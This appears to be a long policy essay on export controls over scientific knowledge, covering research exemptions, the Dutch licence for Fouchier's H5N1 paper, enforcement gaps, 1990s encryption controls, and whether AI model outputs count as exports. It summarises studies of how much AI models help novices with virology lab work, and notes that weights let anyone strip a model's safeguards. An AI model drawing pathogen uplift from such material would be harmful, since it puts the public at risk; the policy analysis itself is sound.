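Scientists discuss their results with students, visitors and foreign colleagues long before a journal prints them. The exemption for published information does not cover those conversations, so export law has a separate exemption for research. In the United States it protects "fundamental research" and depends mainly on whether the researchers are free to publish. The EU and the Australia Group exempt "basic scientific research", meaning work without a practical aim. The difference mattered in 2012, when the Dutch government told a virologist that he needed an export licence to publish a paper on bird flu. American officials dealt with the same paper without using export law.

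### Classification as the tool for restricting research

In the mid-1980s many American scientists feared that efforts to keep sensitive technology from rival countries would also stop them from sharing ordinary research. The Reagan administration responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive concerns federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", and excludes proprietary research and industrial design and production. A university project to build a better diagnostic test is therefore fundamental research if its results would normally appear in a journal.

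The results of such research are to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government is to classify the information, making it an official secret. A few days after the directive, the White House (1985) made each agency responsible for deciding whether to classify a project before awarding the money. Scientists therefore usually know when they accept a grant whether they will be able to publish. This works less well when an unclassified project produces an alarming result. Agencies can review grants later, but by then the researchers may have shared their findings widely with colleagues.

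The directive also leaves room for other controls. Agencies may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", according to the text in *Contract Accord 7*, guidance from UIDP, an association of universities and companies. The EAR and the ITAR rest on statutes, so NSDD-189 does not by itself take research out of export control, and researchers need the exemptions in the regulations for that. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned relieved academics that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memo revealed a loophole.

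NSDD-189 still guides federal practice. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in a memo to the armed services on contracted fundamental research, which the Association of American Universities posted as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The department issued clarifying guidance in a separate May 2010 memo, according to UIDP. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory still cites the directive when explaining export rules to staff. But the directive is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress. The exemptions in the export regulations would remain in force until the agencies amended them.

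### What the American exemption covers

Under section 734.8 of the EAR, technology that comes out of fundamental research is outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. BIS adds in its answers to exporters that the intention is enough, even if no journal accepts the paper.

The exemption does not cover controlled information supplied for the research. Suppose the company in request B lets a university laboratory use its unpublished process for growing a listed bacterium to study the disease it causes. The laboratory can discuss its findings with a student from any foreign country, but showing that student the company's process is a deemed export and may need a licence. If the company intends to publish the process and sends the laboratory a draft for that purpose, BIS treats the draft as published, so the laboratory can show it to the student without a licence.

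Identical information can therefore have a different status depending on where it came from. If a researcher in the laboratory had worked out the same process during the project and planned to put it in the paper, it would be a result of the research and exempt, even though it would be just as useful to a weapon maker.

The exemption depends on what the researchers have agreed to as well as on their stated intentions. They lose it if they accept restrictions on their results for proprietary or national security reasons. LBNL, the Berkeley laboratory, warns its staff about sponsors or government offices that must approve publication, and about limits on the citizenship of people who may join the team. A short review is usually harmless if the sponsor only wants time to file a patent or remove confidential data that it supplied, but a right to block the paper puts the exemption at risk.

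Research that loses the exemption falls under the ordinary rules, and much university research involves no listed item. But for a laboratory working on a listed pathogen, one clause in a funding contract can determine whether a foreign student may see the data.

Charatsis criticises the test in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, which compares the American and European approaches. He sees a logical leap in treating commercial secrecy as a sign of danger. A company may want confidentiality because a process saves it money, while an academic team with no commercial sponsor may discover something that would help a weapon maker. The exemption frees the academic discovery from control but not the company's process. I think he is right about danger but a little unfair to the rule, whose main purpose is to protect open science. Controlling a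 result that a journal will soon publish gains a few months at most.

The ITAR's definition of fundamental research is narrower. It covers only research at accredited universities in the United States, so company laboratories and foreign universities cannot use it. University research also stops being fundamental if the government funds it and attaches specific controls on access and dissemination, or if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publishing the results. In biology, the ITAR definition matters mainly for work on Category XIV agents. Stony Brook University compares the two definitions for its researchers.

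### Research without a practical aim

The EU's dual-use regulation takes its definition of basic scientific research from the international control regimes. The work must be "undertaken principally to acquire new knowledge" of fundamental principles or observable facts, and must not be "primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The definition does not depend on whether the researchers can publish.

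Charatsis traces the idea to the *Frascati Manual*, which the OECD wrote so that governments could count their research spending consistently. A scientist who misclassifies a project under export law may commit a crime, whereas the same mistake in spending statistics does little harm. The manual also recognises "oriented" basic research, which people carry out in the expectation that it will help solve practical problems later. The export definition does not mention this category, which includes much medical research.

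Scientists disagree about what the term means. Charatsis cites interviews with 49 researchers and policymakers, one of whom thought that sequencing the human genome would count as basic research in a non-profit university project but not in a private company. He also reports that Germany and the UK had in practice applied the European exemption by asking whether research was proprietary or open, which is close to the American test.

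| | EAR | ITAR | EU and Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do the researchers intend to publish, and are they free to? | Is this open research at an accredited US university? | Does the work lack a specific practical aim? |
| Can applied research qualify? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does a sponsor's veto over publication end the exemption? | Yes | Yes | Not automatically |

### How American officials handled the bird flu papers

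H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections, although the true death rate was probably lower because mild cases often go unrecorded. Nearly all the patients had been close to infected birds. Two research teams wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread between people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both teams reported that an altered virus could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

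Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded Fouchier's work, and in October it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, to look at the manuscript. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions of both papers without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

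The World Health Organization held its own meeting in February 2012. The participants, who included both lead scientists, wanted full publication. They thought redaction was unworkable because there was no system for getting the missing details to the public health researchers who needed them. The NSABB reconsidered in March, after the authors revised their papers, and this time recommended publishing both. The vote on Fouchier's paper was 12 to 6, and the board wanted some further clarifications before publication. The US government accepted the advice.

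The US government never required an export licence. Charatsis presumes this was because the papers qualified as fundamental research, since the authors meant to publish them and had accepted no secrecy terms. Officials did not classify the papers either. The NSABB could only advise, so the American process depended on scientists and editors being willing to wait.

Redaction might have made the methods subject to export law. If the authors had agreed to withhold them permanently, they would no longer have intended to publish them, and an American scientist might then have needed a licence to send them to a flu laboratory in Vietnam. Export Law Blog discusses a related question in the Dutch case, whether publication alone can turn sensitive material into fundamental research.

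### The Dutch licence

The Dutch government had fewer options. According to a presentation on the website of UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the government thought an export licence for publication was the only instrument it had. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) adds that many officials wanted to block the paper outright but had no legal power to do so. In a March 2012 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, one speaker complained that nobody assessed in advance whether such research was desirable. But the EU's export control list already included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses of the H5 type and technology for them.

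For the WHO meeting, officials had already licensed the release of detailed information to a small group of health experts under strict conditions. *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes a government letter about this licence. Publication was a bigger step. According to Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, this was the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

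Fouchier at first planned to publish without an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman told *Nature* that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 (CIDRAP, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*).

On 23 April 2012 the government brought thirty experts to the foreign ministry in The Hague to discuss the risks and benefits. The Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to parliament about the meeting, names Fouchier and Kawaoka among them. Representatives of *Science*, *Nature*, the WHO and several governments also came. The organisers did not ask the experts for a recommendation.

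Fouchier applied for a licence the next day, under protest, and received it on 27 April. Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for the decision, told parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012) that he had taken into account the NSABB's favourable advice and the American government's decision to follow it. The Dutch result therefore depended partly on the American review, even though the two countries used different legal tools. *Science* published the paper in June, about a month after Kawaoka's appeared in *Nature*.

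### The Haarlem judgment

Erasmus MC still wanted to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. The government rejected its formal objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to the district court in Haarlem. Both sides accepted that the list covered the virus and technology for it, but they disagreed about the two exemptions.

Fouchier's lawyers argued that the work was basic research because he wanted to understand the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. They also argued that it was in the public domain, because other scientists had already described the methods and observed the relevant genetic changes, and his team had only used this knowledge systematically.

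The government replied that the individual stages of the project had practical objectives, even if its overall purpose was fundamental. It also distinguished the methods from the findings, arguing that scientists may have known how to alter a flu virus but did not know what this team's choices would produce. It cited the journal's interest in the paper as evidence.

In September 2013 the court ruled for the government on both points. It held that judges should read the exemptions narrowly, because the regulation's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons. It found that the research was not basic, because making the virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal. The public domain exemption did not apply either, because the team's steps and choices had produced new results, even with known methods. Enemark notes that the court also refused to let researchers decide for themselves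 whether their work was basic, since this would weaken the state's duty under UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The judges accepted that licensing could delay science but gave more weight to monitoring sensitive exports. Fouchier complained that no other EU country would have required a licence, but the judges dismissed this as hypothetical.

The ruling on basic research is hard to limit to dangerous work, because almost every experiment has an immediate practical goal, such as making a cell glow or keeping a tissue alive. The definition depends on what the research is *primarily* directed towards, and scientists often do something practical in order to learn something general. If each stage counts separately, very little laboratory biology qualifies as basic research.

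Fouchier's position also had a weakness, because he stressed the work's uses when he defended it in public. He said in a television interview that health officials could use it to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses and to test vaccines and drugs months before a pandemic. These are good reasons to do the research, but they are hard to reconcile with a legal argument that it had no specific practical aim. The *Frascati Manual*'s category of oriented basic research would have described the project fairly well.

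The court's reasoning about the public domain was stronger, since a new result is not public merely because the methods behind it are. But by that test, almost any paper original enough for a journal is outside the public domain until it is published. Under the EAR, by contrast, sending an unpublished draft to a foreign journal is exempt.

### The appeal

The Amsterdam court of appeal never decided whether the research was basic. It ruled on 18 June 2015, according to Enemark, and the judgment appeared on the judiciary's website on 15 July, according to Charatsis. The court held that Fouchier no longer had a legal interest in the case. He had received the licence he asked for, without conditions, so winning could not improve his position. He had suffered no damage apart from legal fees, and the court would not rule just to settle possible future cases.

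For the same reason, the appeal court held that the government should not have considered the objection and that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case. It therefore annulled the 2013 judgment against Fouchier but also rejected his appeal, so he did not get the ruling he wanted.

Dutch officials nevertheless thought the litigation had vindicated them, according to Arms Control Law. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the decision left the export control system in place, and that requiring a licence was not the same as banning publication. Both statements are correct, but the appeal court did not endorse the government's reading of "basic scientific research", and the only judgment that did has no legal force. The decision also means that a scientist who applies for and gets a licence cannot challenge the requirement, while one who publishes without a licence to test the law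 risks prison.

### The case for each side

The best argument for the Dutch state is that it asked for very little. Officials granted the licence three days after the application, with no changes to the paper, and the requirement gave them time to hear from experts before publication, which could not be undone. A third of the NSABB's members still thought the revised paper could help someone misuse the research in the near term. Fouchier and two colleagues replied that people with bad intentions did not need his paper, because methods for making similar viruses were already in print. Enemark is not persuaded, because a paper gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, work that would otherwise take a reader time and skill.

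Scientists objected partly on principle, and many saw the licence as censorship. The European Society for Virology sided with Fouchier on the exemption for basic research in its *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015). Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, told CIDRAP that it was odd to apply rules for tangible goods to a manuscript. His objection is legally weak, since the regulation expressly covers technology in written form. It is stronger as a point about licensing, because licensing decisions normally depend on the recipient and a journal article has no particular recipient. Charatsis suggests that the real aim was to hold back the information worldwide until the government had weighed the risks.

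The number of papers was also a problem. The virology society estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year with information about listed pathogens. Someone would have to check them all, although most would contain nothing that meets the legal test for controlled technology.

Fouchier thought the list itself made little sense because it did not include H7N9, a bird flu virus that had emerged in China that year and killed 43 of the 135 people known to have caught it (CIDRAP, *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013). The list defines highly pathogenic bird flu mainly by its effects on chickens, and H7N9 caused them little illness at that time. Researchers could therefore have sent a paper on similar H7N9 experiments to a journal without a licence.

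The law's purpose also fits the controversy imperfectly. Much of the worry about these papers was that other laboratories would repeat the experiments and let the virus escape, whereas export controls exist to keep weapons from spreading. A licensing officer can stop a manuscript but has no authority over how a laboratory handles its viruses. Arms Control Law asks whether fears about laboratory safety justify using export controls.

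Charatsis would rather have experts review risky projects at the planning stage, before the laboratory has made anything, as a 2004 report by the US National Research Council recommended. The report listed seven kinds of experiment for review, including those that make a pathogen more transmissible or change which species it can infect. The H5N1 work involved both. Such a review selects research by the type of experiment, so H7N9's absence from a list would not have exempted work on it. Decisions about publication would still require judgment, because experiments sometimes produce results that no reviewer expected.

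Enemark complains that the Dutch government had to choose between refusing a licence and allowing full publication. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", under which scientists could send the complete findings to a list of named recipients. The licence for the WHO meeting suggests that existing law allowed something similar on a small scale. His permit would also give the findings to the diplomats of every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, so that no government could accuse another of hiding weapons research. Targeted export might keep a paper from a lone attacker for a while, but it would not keep it from a state that was secretly breaking the convention.

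### What EU guidance now tells researchers

The EU replaced its dual-use regulation in 2021 but kept the old definition of basic scientific research. That September, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021) gave universities and research institutes non-binding advice on how to apply the rules. It says that export controls are not meant to censor science, but that academic freedom and open-access requirements do not excuse researchers from checking their papers before publication.

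The Commission offers two indicators of whether research is basic, though neither is decisive. One is the technology readiness level, a nine-point scale that NASA developed to describe how close a technology is to practical use. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic, those from levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case decision, and anything higher does not qualify. The other is industry funding, which makes a commercial aim more likely, particularly if the sponsor can review papers or reserve the results for itself.

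The Commission's position on publication is much stricter than the American one. The public domain exemption covers only information that is already in the public domain, so a plan to publish is not enough. Releasing controlled technology without a licence could therefore break the law, even though anyone can read it afterwards. A later researcher who cites the material is not responsible for the earlier breach.

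The Commission reduces the burden by applying the control only to the parts of a paper that contain listed technology, which are rarely the whole paper. In its example, a researcher wants an American journal to publish an article containing controlled information about signal analysers. The EU has a general authorisation for sending such technology to the United States, but the researcher cannot use it because the journal will make the article available worldwide. The Commission advises contacting the national authority to discuss removing or rewriting the controlled passages, or limiting access to them. If that is not feasible, the researcher may need an individual licence.

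This advice would not have settled Fouchier's case. An experiment that shows for the first time that something is possible probably belongs around level 3, where the Commission leaves the decision to the institution and, if necessary, the national authority. The scale also measures how close a technology is to use, which is a poor guide to how much harm a finding could do. Removing the controlled passages would have meant removing the methods, which the NSABB first proposed and the WHO's experts rejected. A European virologist with a similar manuscript today would still be wise to ask the licensing authority before sending it to an American journal.

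## Whether controls on knowledge have worked, and at what cost

The Dutch licence kept nothing secret, because *Science* later published Fouchier's paper. Most controls on knowledge apply to company processes and private conversations, and their record is harder to judge. Judging it involves three separate questions: whether the controls kept useful information from weapons programmes, whether governments can detect a forbidden transfer, and how the controls have burdened scientists and companies. A control that officials can hardly enforce may still keep knowledge from a weapon maker if most people who have it obey the law.

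### What held back past weapons programmes

Studies of past biological weapons programmes suggest that missing documents were seldom the main obstacle. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) puts more weight on "intangible" factors, meaning the staff's skills and how a programme organises its staff. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. A scientist who has grown an organism for years may see at once that a culture is unhealthy without being able to explain how they know. A newcomer learns this by working beside the scientist, so a programme needs teams that stay together and can talk freely.

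Secrecy hinders the development of biological weapons because a covert programme has to limit who talks to whom. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same constraints in large state programmes, in South Africa's smaller one and in the efforts of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In her 2015 book, she concludes that weapons development rarely achieves the expected results, however much a government spends. Her chapter on the American programme is titled "scientific progress, operational failure", and her chapter on the Soviet programme is titled "failed integration".

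In the book review *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) credits the scholar Kathleen Vogel with identifying the importance of tacit knowledge. Vogel studied a 2002 experiment in which American scientists assembled poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Anyone could read the sequence, but the work also relied on skills that the laboratory had built up over years.

These histories are better evidence about skill than about export controls. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the Australia Group did not list organisms until 1991, near the end of the Soviet programme. Most of the programmes therefore struggled at a time when controls on biological knowledge were weak or absent. Sceptics could conclude that the controls are unnecessary, though supporters could reply that if skill is the main obstacle, a government gains a lot by making it harder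 to acquire.

The histories may also exaggerate the difficulty for a small group. Governments wanted arsenals that worked reliably in war, whereas a terrorist might settle for one crude attack. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 to one scientist at a US Army laboratory, who already had the training and needed no foreign help.

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel are right, a month of supervised practice helps a weapon maker more than a folder of protocols. Controls on teaching, consulting and joint laboratory work would then matter more than controls on text. Export law can cover these activities through its rules on release, technical assistance and support for weapons programmes. But the exemption for fundamental research often lets a foreign student learn by practice in an open university laboratory without a licence, so much of the law is most lenient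 where scientists most often pass on their skills.

### Whether AI supplies what text leaves out

Unlike a written protocol, an AI model can answer questions and comment on a photograph of a failed experiment. If models can replace some of the advice of an experienced colleague, written help becomes more useful to a novice and the case for restricting it is stronger.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training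 but no technical instruction, and had to work out which materials to use themselves.

Together, the five tasks modelled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers.

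| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' forecast for completing the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actually completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

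Other results favoured AI slightly. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI modestly reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

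The results for cell culture complicate the argument about tacit knowledge. Researchers expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show some of what a written protocol leaves out, and export law treats a public video as published information, like a paper. Success at this one task was still far from success at the whole workflow, and the organisers had already supplied the building, equipment and materials.

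Participants who had AI lost confidence in it over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about DNA. A novice may not notice an error or know what to ask next. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that new tools such as AI create new problems and require new expertise (summarised in a podcast note, George Mason University, 2024).

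Novices gained far more from AI on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. These were small groups answering test questions, so the figure is not comparable with completion rates in a laboratory. But the contrast suggests that AI helped most with the part of the work that can be put into words.

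People with some training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. The review also reports that the best model scored 43.8% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. People usually learn troubleshooting from a mentor, so this result is some evidence that models can put tacit knowledge into writing.

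The laboratory trial is already dated because its participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Anthropic found greater cause for concern in its own tests of the much newer Fable 5. The trial's results therefore set no upper limit on what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. The trial also did not measure what a trained biologist could do, even with the older models.

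### How much an enforcer can see

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, in a 2018 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe how hard it is for European authorities to police transfers of knowledge. Border checks do little to control transfers made by email or in training sessions, so officials rely heavily on companies' own records and on audits after the transfers have taken place.

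The American deemed-export rule has the same weakness. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2011), between fiscal years 2004 and 2009 the United States approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern, while the Commerce Department's deemed-export licences covered about 3,200 people from those countries.

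Many of the million people worked with technology that needed no licence, so the gap does not mean that they all received controlled technology illegally. But nobody knew how many should have had a licence, and GAO recommended that Commerce find out. The number of applications has changed little while high-technology industries have grown. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 846 deemed-export applications in fiscal year 2003 and 942 in 2021, the last year with statistics in its *Deemed Export Licensing Archive*.

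The Commerce Department once searched more actively for missing licence applications. In 2001 it screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad and referred about 160 cases to its field offices. In 2009 it screened 150 and referred one. Officials told GAO that following specific leads produced better investigations than searching a huge database, but gave no documents to support this. From 2004 to 2009 the department fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for unauthorised releases to foreign nationals. Of the 16 investigations that ended in penalties, nine involved nationals of a single country, which GAO named only in a classified version of its report.

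Officials know little about what happens after they grant a licence. Almost every deemed-export licence comes with security conditions, such as limits on what the foreign national may see. The Commerce Department started a programme in 2006 to check compliance but dropped it after 2007, citing its budget and other priorities.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) found that BIS still relied partly on companies to track which foreign employees could see advanced chip technology, and had no programme for testing whether the companies' safeguards worked. The office also examined 76 of the 17,801 licences that BIS had approved for China over five years and found none that broke the rules. Officials seem to handle applications competently, but they know much less about transfers for which nobody applies.

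Most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's other enforcement suits goods better than knowledge. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, nearly all after a shipment had arrived. An inspector can confirm that a machine is where the buyer said it would be, but can't confirm what an engineer learned from its designer. The bureau also reports 65 criminal convictions that year. One was for a conspiracy involving toxins and chemicals sent to China, and another case concerned Air Force-related technical data that reached a foreign national. These totals depend on how hard officials look and on which violations leave evidence, so they are a poor measure of how often people break the rules.

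Universities are particularly hard to oversee because so many people pass through them. In 2022 GAO recommended that agencies identify the universities at greatest risk and concentrate their advice there. BIS had assigned a special agent to each of 29 research institutions by the end of fiscal year 2023.

### What scientists and companies have paid

The US Department of Commerce asked a panel from industry, universities and government to review the deemed-export rule. Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, led this Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which reported in 2007. The committee accepted that the controls could keep advanced civilian technology from foreign armed forces and terrorists. But it warned that American employers bore costs that their overseas competitors did not, when 65% of US manufacturers were reporting shortages of qualified staff, particularly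 scientists and engineers.

The committee wanted the government to apply the rule to fewer technologies and to consider more than a person's most recent citizenship. BIS asked for public comments on both ideas in 2008, as the *Record of Comments* shows, but it kept its nationality test.

The National Research Council's *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009), written by a committee that included former senior security officials, went further. It argued that controls designed for the Cold War were now damaging American security as well as the economy, because the United States no longer led every field and needed foreign scientists and their ideas. It recommended removing items from the control lists unless officials could justify keeping them, and letting exporters appeal to an independent panel. Both reports relied largely on expert judgment, and many of their committee members came from institutions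 that had to follow the rules. The reports make a good case that the controls do harm, but they do not show how much security the government would lose by relaxing them.

Confusion about the rules can waste time. The National Institutes of Health followed Commerce's advice on the meaning of "use" technology and applied for 37 deemed-export licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before telling the agency that it no longer needed to apply. If a large federal research agency and its regulator could misunderstand each other for that long, a small biotechnology company has little chance of getting every case right. GAO found that Commerce had no plan for explaining the rule to such companies.

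The government has also chosen not to apply the deemed-export rule to a technology it cares about a great deal. When it restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it excluded releases to Chinese nationals working in the United States, because officials decided that access to foreign talent was worth more than the added security. Companies that commented on the exclusion said that ending it would hurt recruitment and force out experienced employees.

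Waiting times have risen for export licences of all kinds. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, officials processed nearly 38,000 applications that year and took 38 days on average. In calendar year 2025 they processed about 30,500 and took 62 days on average, partly because of a 43-day government shutdown. Semiconductor companies reported waiting an average of 76 days for licences to export chips to allies in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

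An exporter may need to know which control list entry covers its product before it can decide whether to apply for a license. In 2023, companies that asked BIS this question waited an average of 201 days for an answer. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warns of a growing compliance burden as Commerce concentrates on enforcement and engages less with industry. BIS still answers questions, and reports 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before.

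The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 85% of the export license applications it processed in fiscal year 2023, refused 2% and returned the rest without a decision. Most of the waiting therefore falls on exporters whose plans officials do not want to stop. These figures cover goods as well as knowledge, and they exclude cases where the controls discouraged a laboratory from hiring a student or researchers from proposing a collaboration.

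### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption is the standard example of a failed control on knowledge. Until the end of 1996, the US government treated most encryption software as a military item. Companies could generally sell it to ordinary customers abroad only with short keys, typically 40 bits long, which a determined attacker could find by trying every possibility. Netscape therefore offered its web browser with strong encryption in the United States and weak encryption abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one of the weak keys in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers.

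People abroad could obtain strong encryption despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case without charges. PGP's source code could lawfully leave the country in printed books, and in 1997 European volunteers scanned the books and turned them back into working software. Foreign companies also wrote their own programs. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

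Weak keys remained in some software long after the government relaxed its export rules in 2000, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites use them. Encryption still takes up much of BIS's time, accounting for 1,100 of the 3,700 classification requests the agency completed in fiscal year 2023.

Export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which probably made eavesdropping easier for a few years. But the people with the strongest reasons to hide their messages, whom the policy most needed to delay, could download a free encryption program, while the public was left with weaker protection.

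The comparison with biology holds for anything that is easy to copy and available abroad. An American licence requirement will not keep a method for growing a bacterium from a country whose scientists already use it. The comparison also holds for knowledge that protects people. Restricting information about diagnosis or vaccines could leave the public less safe, as weak encryption did.

Biological know-how takes more skill to use than encryption software. A person who copied PGP had a working tool within minutes and did not need to understand the mathematics. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 94% of participants failed to complete the core laboratory tasks, even with a well-equipped laboratory and full access to the internet. Demand differs too. Millions of people and nearly every bank wanted strong encryption, which gave foreign companies a large market, but very few people need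 an unpublished process for producing a dangerous pathogen in bulk. A control on that process can therefore last longer than the encryption rules did, though this advantage will shrink if automated equipment replaces laboratory skill.

### What defenders can claim

Controls that only delay a weapons programme, without making knowledge permanently unavailable, can be enough, because governments fall, funding runs out and inspectors or spies get more time to notice. A programme that cannot hire an experienced consultant has to learn by trial and error, which takes time and money. If tacit knowledge is as important as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, losing one good teacher could delay a programme more than losing many documents. A buyer who has to approach several suppliers also creates more chances for one of them to raise the alarm.

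Controls also let prosecutors act early. Prosecutors could convict Roth for the unauthorised transfers alone, without proving that anyone had used his data in a weapon. In biology, a government can likewise step in when someone sends the know-how, instead of waiting for evidence of an attack. The rules also express a norm. An employee uneasy about a foreign customer's questions can point to a law that all the Australia Group's participants have agreed to support, which is easier than accusing the customer of lying. But a norm has limited power over a determined state. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

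Deterrence is the hardest benefit to establish. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress predicted that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by the end of 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred. Export controls may have deterred someone, but the work may also have proved too difficult, or hardly anyone may have wanted to try.

Researchers cannot distinguish deterrence from an absence of demand, because in both cases there is no application, no investigation and no attack. Counting refusals does not help, since a weapon maker who expects a refusal will not apply. Comparing countries does not help either, because biological weapons programmes are rare and governments that adopt controls differ in many other ways from those that do not. The most useful evidence would come from the files of an exposed programme, if they recorded what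 its staff tried to obtain, who turned them down and what they did next. Even those files would probably contain more about failed attempts to buy machines than about conversations that never took place.

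## Whether an AI model's answer is a controlled export

Export officials seldom have a record of what one engineer teaches another in a laboratory. A company that runs an AI model can log every question and answer, so evidence is easier to find. But the law is harder to apply to a model's answer, because officials wrote it for people who send information they already have, and a model generates its answer after the request arrives.

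### Weights, access and outputs

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model and remove its safeguards. Access is the ability to send questions to a copy that someone else runs, usually through a website. An output is the text or code the model returns. If a student in Brazil questions a model that runs in California, the weights stay in California and only the outputs reach Brazil.

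A model's weights fit export law most easily. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But ordinary users of an online model never receive its weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.

Access to a model is harder to classify as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, compares such access to cloud computing, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats as a service outside the Export Administration Regulations. A user who sends a question and reads the reply never sees the model's code or weights, and BIS does not count potential access to technology as a release.

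Outputs avoid this difficulty because the user plainly receives them. Whether an output needs a licence then depends on what it contains, as it would for an email. A government that locked up the weights would not stop a foreign user from getting a controlled answer through a website. Equally, a rule about answers would not easily justify cutting off a whole country, because the answers its residents might one day request do not exist yet. (The Commerce Department's short-lived order of June 2026 named two models, not any kind of answer.)

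### The argument that the provider is an exporter

The Law Reform Institute, an American organisation that works on AI policy and export law, makes the case for treating outputs as exports in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Its argument has four steps:

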